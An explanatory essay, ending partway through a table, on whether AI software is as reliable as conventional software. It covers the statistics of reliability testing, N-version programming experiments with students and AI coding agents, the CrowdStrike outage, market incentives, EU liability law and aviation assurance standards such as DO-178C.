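# Is AI software as reliable as conventional software, and should its developers adopt stricter assurance?

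## What does it mean for software to be reliable, and how can anyone know that it is?

Software reliability is the branch of engineering that studies how often programs fail in use and how much confidence in predictions of this is justified. Research on it began in the early 1970s and became more pressing as computers took over control of aircraft, railway signals and reactors, where a failure can kill people. AI systems now raise the same questions because companies offer them as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

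A *failure* is an occasion on which a system does not do what it should. A *fault* is a defect in code, data or design that can cause a failure, and a *bug* is a fault in code. A faulty program may rarely fail, because a fault causes failures only on inputs that trigger it. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same missile-defence program. One student typed y[i] where the formula needed y[j], so that line used the wrong coordinate every time it ran, but the program failed on only 1,297 of a million test cases.

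*Reliability* is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. Software does not wear out, and a given piece of code is either right or wrong for a given input. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, attributes the element of chance to the inputs, which arrive in an unpredictable sequence and sometimes trigger faults in the program. Reliability therefore depends on how a program is used as well as on its code, so the same program can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another.

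*Assurance* is confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the work and evidence that justify that confidence. A system can be highly reliable without assurance if its developers happened to build it well and nobody checked.

### Reliability and safety

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues) sets out the field's standard vocabulary and lists reliability and safety as separate attributes of a dependable system. A system can have either without the other. Swedish State Railways once ran signals around Gothenburg with two separately written programs, and whenever the two disagreed, the signals turned red. Each disagreement was a failure, but it only made a train wait, so such a railway could fail every week without hurting anyone.

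The opposite case, in which software meets its specification (the precise statement of what a system must and must not do) but still causes harm, is worse. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, mentions several aircraft accidents that came from "mode confusion", in which the software behaved as its designers intended but the pilots expected something else. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, counts it as one because its definition includes cases where the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. This is sensible, because a definition that measured programs only against their specifications would count software as fully reliable even if following the specification made an aircraft crash.

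The committee also distinguished requirements from specifications. The requirement on a radiotherapy machine is that the patient receives a certain dose, while the specification of its software concerns signals at certain ports. Someone has to show that the right signals will produce the right dose, and that argument depends on assumptions about the hardware, the staff and the patient. The committee thought that mistakes in working out the requirements cause the largest share of failures and that bugs cause only a tiny proportion, except for security holes, most of which are in the code. These proportions deserve some caution because they are the judgement of experienced people, and the same committee complained that nobody collects good data on software failures.

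*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of AI agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still score well.

### The model and the software around it

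An AI system has two parts that fail in different ways. The *model* is the trained network, whose behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than written rules. The conventional software around it trains the model, serves it to users, restricts what it may do and monitors what it does.

When the conventional part fails, an engineer can usually reproduce the failure, trace it to particular lines of code, change them and check that the failure has gone. A fault in the model can't be traced to particular lines, because it may lie in the training data or across a great many learned numbers. The usual remedies are further training or a restriction in the surrounding software. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents built on language models can vary from one run to the next under identical conditions, so repeating a run settles little. They test separately whether an agent copes with a harmless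 rewording, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". They also inject faults into the agent's surroundings, such as a tool that times out or returns a garbled reply. A failed task can therefore start in the model, in the software around it, or in how the model responds when that software fails, and evidence that one part is reliable does not show that the other is.

### Where the evidence comes from

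Confidence in software can rest on how it was developed, on how it has performed in tests and use, or on analysis of the product itself.

Evidence about the process includes review records, staff qualifications, and controls that ensure the software in the field is the version the testers examined. The National Research Council's committee considered a rigorous process essential for preserving the chain of evidence, but did not accept it as evidence of dependability in itself. The committee therefore disagreed with certification schemes that require heavier procedures for more critical components and then treat compliance as evidence of a minuscule failure rate.

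Tests exercise the whole system, so they can catch problems that nobody thought to analyse. The committee would not call any software dependable without extensive testing, even software with a mathematical proof behind it. It objected to relying on tests alone, partly because even large test suites run through only a small fraction of the paths in a program, and partly for statistical reasons.

Analysis of the product ranges from simple automatic checks, such as a compiler's check that a program never treats text as a number, to formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets its specification. Analysis can cover every input at once, which no test campaign can. But its conclusions depend on assumptions about the processor, the environment and the operators, any of which may be false.

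The committee wanted developers to combine all of this into an explicit argument that an outsider could examine, and put the burden of proof on them. Engineers call such an argument a *safety case* when its conclusion is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. How much of the argument must rest on analysis depends on how much testing can show, which can be calculated.

### How much testing can show

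Suppose that a system fails on each use with some unknown probability p, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean runs wants to know which values of p are still believable. The usual convention is to reject any value that would have produced so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

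(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95% confidence, n runs without a failure rule out a failure probability above 3/n, but not a lower one.

If a buyer will tolerate one failure in 10,000 tasks from an AI agent, the developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the agent meets this standard. This is feasible if each task takes a minute and a machine can check the result. If each task takes an hour, the tests take 30,000 hours, which the developer can spread over many copies of the agent, and somebody has to judge 30,000 results. If the agent fails once during testing, the required total rises to about 47,000 runs.

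Rabanser and colleagues cite a target from American aviation of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the same reasoning, with hours in place of runs, showing that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion hours without such an error, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

The rule of three also shows how little an ordinary test campaign establishes. Knight and Leveson admitted a program to their experiment only after it had passed 200 random test cases. By the rule, passing those tests excludes only failure probabilities above 1.5%. The worst program they admitted later failed 9,656 times in a million, or just under 1%. A program that bad has roughly one chance in seven of passing 200 tests, so it is unsurprising that one of the 27 programs did.

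All of this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they often aren't in real projects. Testers tend to pick cases that are easy to write down and mark, and these differ from what users do. Even a careful sample can be skewed on purpose. Knight and Leveson's million test cases were all unusual radar events, which they equated with about twenty years of operation by assuming that one such event occurs every ten minutes. The failure rate from those tests therefore can't be read as a failure rate per hour of ordinary service.

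The version must also stay the same. A repair produces a different program, so strictly the count of clean runs starts again from zero. This matters because changes can introduce defects. The National Research Council cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls, 242 of which were caused by faulty software. In 192 of those 242, the developers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software after its first release. For an AI system, new learned numbers, new standing instructions to the model or a new tool each produce a different system, and the old clean runs are only indirect evidence of its reliability.

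Finally, the probability p describes inputs drawn at random from normal use, so it does not apply when someone chooses inputs deliberately. If one input in a trillion breaks a system, ordinary users will almost never encounter it, but an attacker who finds it once can use it every time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this limit and confine their measurements to natural variation and incidental faults.

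A more basic difficulty is also that somebody must recognise a failure when it happens. Knight and Leveson compared every output with that of a twenty-eighth program, which had itself come through several million tests. They acknowledged that this comparison would not have detected a fault common to all 28 programs.

### Extreme targets

Butler and Finelli worked through the case of a flight-control program that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure, which is over a million years. With 10,000 copies on test the wait falls to 114 years. (The million years exceed the 340,000 above because this target is ten times stricter per hour. The gap is less than tenfold because Butler and Finelli count the average wait for a failure, which is only a third of the clean time that would support a claim at 95% confidence.)

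Butler and Finelli then considered ways around the problem, including the *reliability growth model*, a formula that extrapolates from the pace at which testers have found and removed bugs so far. At ten inputs a second, the flight-control target allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. They took failure data from six real programs and assumed, generously, that the downward trend would continue until it reached the target. In one program, removing six bugs had reduced the failure probability to about 0.0008 per input, and the trend line reached the target after 23. But the bugs left late in testing rarely cause failures, so they take a long time to find. Finding just the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

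Butler and Finelli's argument leaves room for measuring the reliability of slow systems by testing, because test time depends on the number of inputs in a mission and the time each test takes. If a system receives one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target drops to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control does not work like that, but it shows that they did not prove that software reliability can never be measured. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can justify a figure for software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, Ashmore argued, those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

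Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Part of their argument concerns what a reasonable observer should believe after t hours without a failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely, the chance of a further s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, then, the chance of another thousand is one half. To be confident of a billion hours, the observer must either have seen roughly a billion failure-free hours or have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible grounds, including growth models, models of the system's structure and appeals to good engineering practice. They found that combining evidence raises the level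 of reliability one can defend, but not enough to reach the extreme targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that one can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli saw only two options and liked neither. Society can accept the lower reliability that tests can confirm, or it can require higher reliability and accept that tests won't confirm it. Aviation has in effect chosen the second option, which is why it relies so heavily on the other kinds of evidence.

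### Why redundant versions do not multiply reliability

Hardware engineers have long built dependable machines from less dependable parts by installing three of each and taking a majority vote. This works when the parts fail independently, which is a fair assumption for parts that wear out if they have separate casings and power supplies. It does not protect against *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several parts together. Three copies of one program are an extreme case because they share every fault, so an input that causes one to fail will cause all three to fail. Separate backups can fail too. In September 2004, a countdown timer reached zero and shut down the voice system at an air traffic control centre in California, and the backup failed within a minute of taking over.

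The obvious improvement is to have separate teams write separate programs from one specification. This method, called *N-version programming*, dates from the late 1970s. It is attractive because if each of three versions fails with probability p, independently of the others, then two or more fail together with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p². In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in a million executions. A system that takes the majority vote of the three would fail about three times in a trillion, and at one execution a second its chance of failing in an hour would be about 10⁻⁸. Developers could test each version to an achievable level of reliability, then calculate the higher reliability of the voted system. Without independence, the same system's hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

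Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program alone from the same specification, which earlier use had cleared of ambiguities. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the tests, including two in which eight failed. If the failures were independent, about 127 such cases would be expected, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations.

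About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line at an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The programmers had not talked to each other, and the programs with common faults came from both universities, but they had struggled with the same difficult parts of the problem.

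Knight and Leveson had tested only one application, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. They concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Other researchers' experiments supported the main result.

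*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Agents from several vendors worked from the original specification in three programming languages and produced 48 programs that passed the entrance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Varying the vendor and language helped less than one might hope. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the overlap arose because agents computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

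Ron and colleagues nevertheless read their result as strong support for voting. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible trios. This threefold reduction is a real gain, and an extra version now costs little. But if the programs had failed independently at that average rate, the trios would have averaged less than one failure per million. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures among the single versions. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

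Better versions might avoid this problem, but tests could not establish that they do. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

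## Why is ordinary commercial software unreliable?

Few commercial programs have to meet a target like one failure in a billion hours. Developers release commercial software with known and unknown faults, then repair the ones that trouble customers most. The number of faults and the damage they cause are hard to measure, and many commonly cited figures are less reliable than they seem.

### Faults per thousand lines

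The usual measure is *fault density*, the number of faults per thousand lines of code. Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012) gathered other researchers' published figures in *An Overview of Software Defect Density*. According to lecture slides from Colorado State University (2025), the mean across 109 projects was 7.5 faults per thousand lines and the median was 4. At the median density, a million-line program would contain 4,000 faults.

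The 109 projects are not a random sample, because many companies keep their fault counts private. More seriously, researchers can count only the faults that somebody has found. A program with millions of users and hard-working testers may therefore have a higher recorded fault density than one nobody uses. The density also depends on when the faults are counted. Bugasura, a software vendor, repeats an estimate that Microsoft found 10 to 20 faults per thousand lines in its own tests and about 0.5 in released products. This second-hand estimate deserves little weight, but it illustrates how much the density can change between testing and release.

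The slides also list one engineer's benchmarks, which run from below 0.1 for critical software to as many as 10 for typical business applications. Together, these sources suggest that ordinary released software has between one and ten known faults per thousand lines, with the better products below that range. They don't support a more precise estimate. Fault density alone doesn't determine the failure rate, which also depends on how people use the program.

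### What failures cost

Estimates of the national cost of bad software vary even more. In 2002, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that inadequate software testing cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year. The researchers surveyed developers and users in two sectors, transport equipment manufacturing and financial services, and scaled the results up to the whole economy. They estimated that users bore more than half of the cost. Twenty years later, the Consortium for Information and Software Quality, an industry body, put the American cost of poor software quality at $2.41 trillion for 2022, about 40 times as much. It combined other people's estimates and counted far more, including losses to cybercrime and failed projects. Better programming could not save all of that total, which is nearly a tenth of national output.

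Failed projects are no better documented. The National Research Council cites a British survey of 1,027 projects, of which only 130 succeeded. Of the more than 500 projects to develop new software, three succeeded. But the survey had only 38 respondents, and the Council's committee complained that few such surveys publish their definitions or raw data.

Single incidents are easier to examine than national totals, especially when the company responsible publishes an account of its mistakes.

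### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the program itself from time to time, and between those releases it sends out small data files with new rules that describe suspicious behaviour.

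CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a February 2024 version of the program that introduced a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. When the program tried to read it, it read memory beyond the end of the list of 20 values and crashed Windows.

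CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule both by hand and automatically, but the 12 fixed automatic test cases all had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A separate program, the validator, checked each new rule before release, but it assumed that the code would supply 21 values, as the definition specified. CrowdStrike had also stress-tested one early rule but did not require this for every later rule. Microsoft's certification process could not have caught the fault either, since it tested each release of Falcon with the data files that existed at the time.

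The rule reached so many machines at once because CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then affected computers were crashing each time they restarted, and many needed someone to delete the file by hand. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were affected. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines that ran Falcon were back online. The insurance firm Parametrix used a model to estimate the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. This estimate omits smaller firms and most of the world outside the United States.

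The remedies were ordinary. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a check that compares the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code. Six days later, it added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. Either check would have prevented the crash, and a staged release would have limited it to a small share of machines.

### Why developers release faulty software

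**Complexity** is the most obvious cause. The CrowdStrike fault was a mismatch between a definition and code that were each consistent on their own. The opportunities for such mismatches grow quickly, because a program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. Ten parts make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. After the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to NASA managers' wish to cut back tests of the Shuttle's software. He warned that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

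Developers also build on other people's code, usually without reading it, and inherit its faults. That code often depends on further code. In December 2021 a security flaw became public in Log4j, a free component, maintained by volunteers, that programs use to record events. Many companies could not tell whether they were exposed, because Log4j had entered their products inside other components.

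**Vague or changing requirements** produce faults that careful coding cannot prevent. The National Research Council describes a handheld satellite receiver that an American soldier in Afghanistan used to set the coordinates of an air strike. When he changed the battery, the device reset the coordinates to its own position, as it was designed to do. He then pressed "Fire", and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. Commercial projects rarely carry such stakes, but their requirements often change. In *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996), an article about the Shuttle's programmers, the software researcher John Munson complained that most organisations start large projects without a detailed plan. The customer then changes the design while the programmers are writing the code, and each change can introduce new faults.

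**Buyers cannot see quality before they buy.** George Akerlof analysed this problem for second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), and Ross Anderson applied the analysis to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Suppose a carefully written program is worth $200 to a buyer and costs $160 a copy to produce, while a careless one is worth $100 and costs $80. A buyer who can't tell them apart, and thinks both equally likely, will pay at most $150. The careful developer loses money at that price and must leave the market or become careless. Buyers then expect careless software and pay no more than $100. The careful program disappears even though its value exceeds its cost by $40 a copy, compared with $20 for the careless one.

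Reviews, reputation and trial periods give buyers in real markets some protection against this. A trial shows whether a program is pleasant to use, but not whether it has rare, serious failures. By the rule of three, a customer who uses a program 300 times without a failure has ruled out only failure rates above 1%. Certificates could also help, but the National Research Council found that only a handful of commercial products went above the fourth of seven grades in the leading scheme for software security.

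**The first product on the market often wins.** People want the software their colleagues use, and once they have learned it and stored their files in it, switching is difficult. A company that releases a better product a year later may find no customers left. Anderson concluded that it is rational to release early and fix the problems by the third version. The same pressure exists inside companies that don't sell software. Quinn Larson, whom Fishman interviewed, left the Shuttle team to program the saws that cut memory chips at Micron, but went back within the year. At Micron there were no meetings or records, and the engineers mainly wanted the program quickly.

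**Repairs after release are cheap for the producer.** When software came on disks, a serious fault could mean posting new disks to every customer. A producer can now send a repair to millions of machines for almost nothing, so it has less reason to find faults before release. Customers still suffer the failures that happen before the repair arrives, if it arrives at all. Electronic Design's *Writing Software Right the First Time* notes that vendors may not issue updates for older devices, and that nobody has definitively calculated what repairs cost. Even a fault that the operator knows about can cause a failure before it is repaired. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the countdown timer that later silenced the Californian air traffic control centre, and was already distributing a patch. It had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days in the meantime, but they didn't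 do so.

**Licence terms leave most of the loss with the customer.** A typical licence supplies the program "as is" and limits damages to roughly what the customer paid. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Such terms rest on a widespread belief that software cannot be any better. In an opinion piece in the trade magazine Electronic Design, an expert witness recalls an eminent lawyer who wanted special product liability laws for software because, in the lawyer's view, nobody could make it safe and reliable. The witness also recalls testifying that an operating system full of serious problems was standard practice in the industry.

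### What the Space Shuttle's software cost

Leveson (2020) cites the Space Shuttle's on-board software as evidence that software doesn't have to be unreliable for technical reasons, even though nearly all of it is. This software flew the spacecraft through launch, orbit and landing, and a fault at the wrong moment could have killed the crew.

National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts the Shuttle's software at about 420,000 lines, which was not especially large, with another 1.4 million lines of supporting software to build, test and simulate it. About 275 people worked on it. Fishman reports that they spent roughly a third of their effort before anyone wrote code. One upgrade, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, changed 6,366 lines and had a specification of 2,500 pages. Programmers and testers reported to different managers and competed to find faults.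 Whenever they found one, they removed it, identified its cause, corrected the step in their process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for others like it. After a rounding error stopped the Shuttle's robot arm in a training simulator, they found the same kind of calculation in eight other places, one of which could have interrupted contact with the ground.

Fishman gives the group's budget as $35 million a year, which later writers often repeat as the cost of the software. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) counted more of the work and put the cost at well over $100 million a year. About $60 million of this went to the development contractors and about $24 million to the main test laboratory. The total still excluded the engine software and some of the contractors. At that rate, each line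 of code cost at least $250 a year, mostly for maintaining and upgrading a program that already worked.

The results were very good, though not as good as their reputation. According to Fishman, the last three versions had one fault each and the last 11 had 17 in total, while comparable commercial programs would have had 5,000. He gives no source for the commercial figure. One fault in 420,000 lines is about 0.002 per thousand lines, but most of those lines were old code that had already been debugged in earlier versions. Updates between 1983 and 1991 changed about 11,000 lines on average, and one fault in 11,000 changed lines is about 0.09 per thousand. An account of the project on AgileConnection uses this stricter measure and reports fewer than 0.1 faults per thousand changed lines over five years.

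James Orr, who tested the Shuttle's software before the first flight, reports in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) that when Challenger was lost, for reasons unrelated to software, the program still contained more than 300 faults that engineers would discover over the next 25 years. If the program was then about as long as in 1993, it had roughly 0.75 faults per thousand lines. This is well below the commercial average, but not below the figure that people quote for Microsoft's released products. The comparison is unfair to the Shuttle, because few commercial teams have spent 25 years looking for every remaining fault. But it suggests that the gap between the best software and good commercial software is smaller than it appears from Fishman's numbers.

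Some of those faults could have killed a crew. Orr lists seven that were aboard for a flight or a launch attempt, all before the Challenger accident. Engineers found five of them only during the pause in flights after the accident. The most alarming appeared in September 1981, when astronauts were rehearsing an emergency landing in a simulator. All four main computers, which ran the same program, froze together, and a fifth computer with separately written software took over. The failure could happen only if the third engine stopped between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second, so it was very unlikely in flight, but the fault had been aboard for the Shuttle's first mission. Orr records no potentially fatal fault on any flight after 1988. By the end of the programme, NASA estimated the chance that a software fault would destroy a Shuttle during launch at 1 in 4,400 per flight.

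### Is unreliability a rational choice?

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who had worked at NASA, doubted that the agency spent its money well. Asked about the Shuttle's software, he said, "I think they might be better off with buggy software." John D. Cook, who quotes him, gives the example of better software that raises a mission's chance of success from 98% to 99% but doubles the mission's price. For the same money, an agency could fly two ordinary missions and expect 1.96 successes instead of 0.99. Cook argues that the choice is between different probabilities of failure at different prices, though people imagine that they can choose software without bugs.

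NASA's risk figures lend this some support. By the end of the programme, the agency estimated the total risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 90 per flight. Software faults during launch accounted for only about 2% of that, so even perfect code would hardly have made the crews safer. The case is stronger for much everyday software. If a photo editor crashes and the user loses a minute's work, most customers would be worse off paying more to prevent it, and paying to remove the last, rarest faults would be especially poor value.

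But Cook's arithmetic counts a failure as the cost of one mission. It doesn't apply when the loss is a crew or the privacy of stolen medical records, because a second attempt can't restore either. It also assumes that failures are independent. When 8 million computers crash on the same morning, a hospital can't borrow a working machine from the next department, and the airline that would have taken a stranded passenger has grounded its own flights.

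The defence also assumes that somebody weighed the costs and chose. But the producer decides how much to test, while customers and bystanders bear most of the losses. Customers can't see how much care the producer took, so they can't reward it. Software also moves from settings where failure is harmless to settings where it isn't. In 2005 computer viruses disabled radiotherapy machines in England and Boston that hospitals had connected to the internet. The National Research Council warned that such connections expose programs designed for isolated computers.

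The CrowdStrike case is hard to defend even on Cook's terms, because his argument concerns the expensive last step from good software to nearly perfect software, and the missing precautions were cheap and well known. Mass-market producers can also spread the cost of care much more widely than NASA could, since the Shuttle's software had one customer and ran on a handful of spacecraft. Its entire budget was $100 million a year in 1993 prices, which would come to about $12 a machine if shared among the 8 million machines that crashed in July 2024. That sum might not buy the same quality in a product that changes every day, but it suggests that weak incentives explain more of the unreliability than the expense does.

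### What is changing the economics

An undiscovered fault costs a software producer nothing, and for decades most faults stayed hidden because finding them took skilled people. AI systems are making the search much cheaper. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched widely used free software for security holes. They found 54 holes that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. In March 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, reported that its model Claude had found 22 security holes in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. A month later Anthropic claimed that a newer model had found thousands of serious holes, including some in every major operating system and browser. Outsiders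 could check few of these at the time, because most had not yet been fixed and Anthropic withheld the details.

Attackers can run the same kind of search, so a producer can no longer count on its old faults staying hidden. Repairing faults has not become easier as quickly as finding them, because a person who knows the code must usually confirm each report and approve the change. Poor reports add to this work. In January 2026, the volunteers behind curl, a program that transfers data in billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported faults after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI.

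The European Union is shifting some of the cost of faults onto producers. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network. It forbids producers to release products with known exploitable security holes and requires them to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From 11 September 2026, producers must report a security hole within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it, but the duties on design and updates are not due to begin until 11 December 2027. Because the Act deals with security, it does little about faults that only make a program give wrong answers.

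The new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, goes further in one respect by treating software like any other product. People harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the producer was negligent, and no licence term can remove that right. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Volunteers who give software away outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its own product is liable for the defects. Claims can cover death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim, however, so an airline in Delta's position would still have to rely on its contract to recover lost revenue.

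## How do aviation and similar industries assure their software, and what does it cost?

An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has accepted the manufacturer's evidence that the aircraft, including its software, is safe. Manufacturers usually produce the software evidence by following DO-178C, a guideline that industry and regulators wrote together and issued in 2012. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011, later revised) describes DO-178C as essentially a set of supplements to the 1992 version, DO-178B. Most research on whether the approach works concerns DO-178B, but much of it still applies because DO-178C mainly adds to that version.

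### From hazard to approval

Thrust reversers, which turn an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, make a good example. The software should let the pilot open them on the ground and never in the air. (What follows is simplified, since real aircraft have several layers of locks.)

Assurance starts with a hazard analysis of the whole aircraft. Engineers ask what would happen if a function failed, worked incorrectly or activated when it shouldn't. If the thrust reversers fail to open on landing, the aircraft needs more runway but still has its brakes. If one opens in flight, the pilots can lose control. This happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, and all 223 people aboard died.

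The engineers then put each outcome into one of five severity classes, from "catastrophic" to "no effect". A catastrophic outcome is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Under American rules, no single failure may cause such an outcome, and the outcome must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

Rushby derives that number from a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, it has 100 such conditions. To keep the expected losses to about one over the life of the fleet, each condition must occur at most once in 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ hours. Modern types sell in the thousands, but the number has stayed the same. By the same calculation, a fleet of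 5,000 would have about 50 expected losses if every condition occurred at exactly the maximum allowed rate.

An open reverser in flight is catastrophic, so software that could cause it must meet Level A, the strictest of five assurance levels. DO-178C applies only after this level has been assigned. Engineers turn the aim of keeping the reversers shut in flight into a software requirement, such as "permit reverse thrust only if the pilot has selected it and either the landing gear is carrying the aircraft's weight or the wheels are spinning". Programmers write code to meet this requirement, testers write tests for it, and the team keeps records linking each requirement to its code and tests.

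The testers must work from the requirements rather than the code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that a tester who starts from the code tends to assume that whatever it does is correct, and can't notice a requirement that nobody implemented. Tools then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If the tests never reached some line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

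Some of the checks require independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as verification by someone other than the item's author. The regulator also reviews the work at set stages, though the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of this to the manufacturer's own engineers, whom it approves. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest. The argument for delegation is that insiders know the system better than visitors do and there are more of them.

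The FAA approves only complete aircraft and engines, because many hazards come from interactions between systems that seem separate. Rushby cites an incident during takeoff in which false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused another system to retract the slats, panels on the front of the wing that add lift at low speed.

Approval covers one version of the software, so each later change means repeating part of the work. In *Safety-Critical Software*, Osepchuk describes how one new requirement can mean doing a new hazard analysis, changing the design, manuals and operator training, rerunning the safety tests, and getting a new certification. CrowdStrike, by contrast, could send an untested rule to millions of computers in little over an hour.

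### What the levels mean

The table lists the levels of DO-178C. The objective counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells test tools. Some other published counts of the independent objectives are slightly lower.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate of that effect, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives with independence | Tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 | every condition within every decision |
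| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 | every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 | every statement |
| D | Minor | none given | 26 | 5 | every high-level requirement |
| E | None | none given | 0 | 0 | nothing |

Each level keeps the coverage requirements of the levels below it. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B: a stricter coverage test and a check on any machine code the compiler adds that has no counterpart in the source code. Levels A and B differ more in how many checks need a second person.

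Outside aviation, the main standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general. The railway, chemical and car industries have adapted it. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a range of tolerable failure rates for a safety function.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function works continuously | Probability of failure when called on, if the function rarely acts |
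|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
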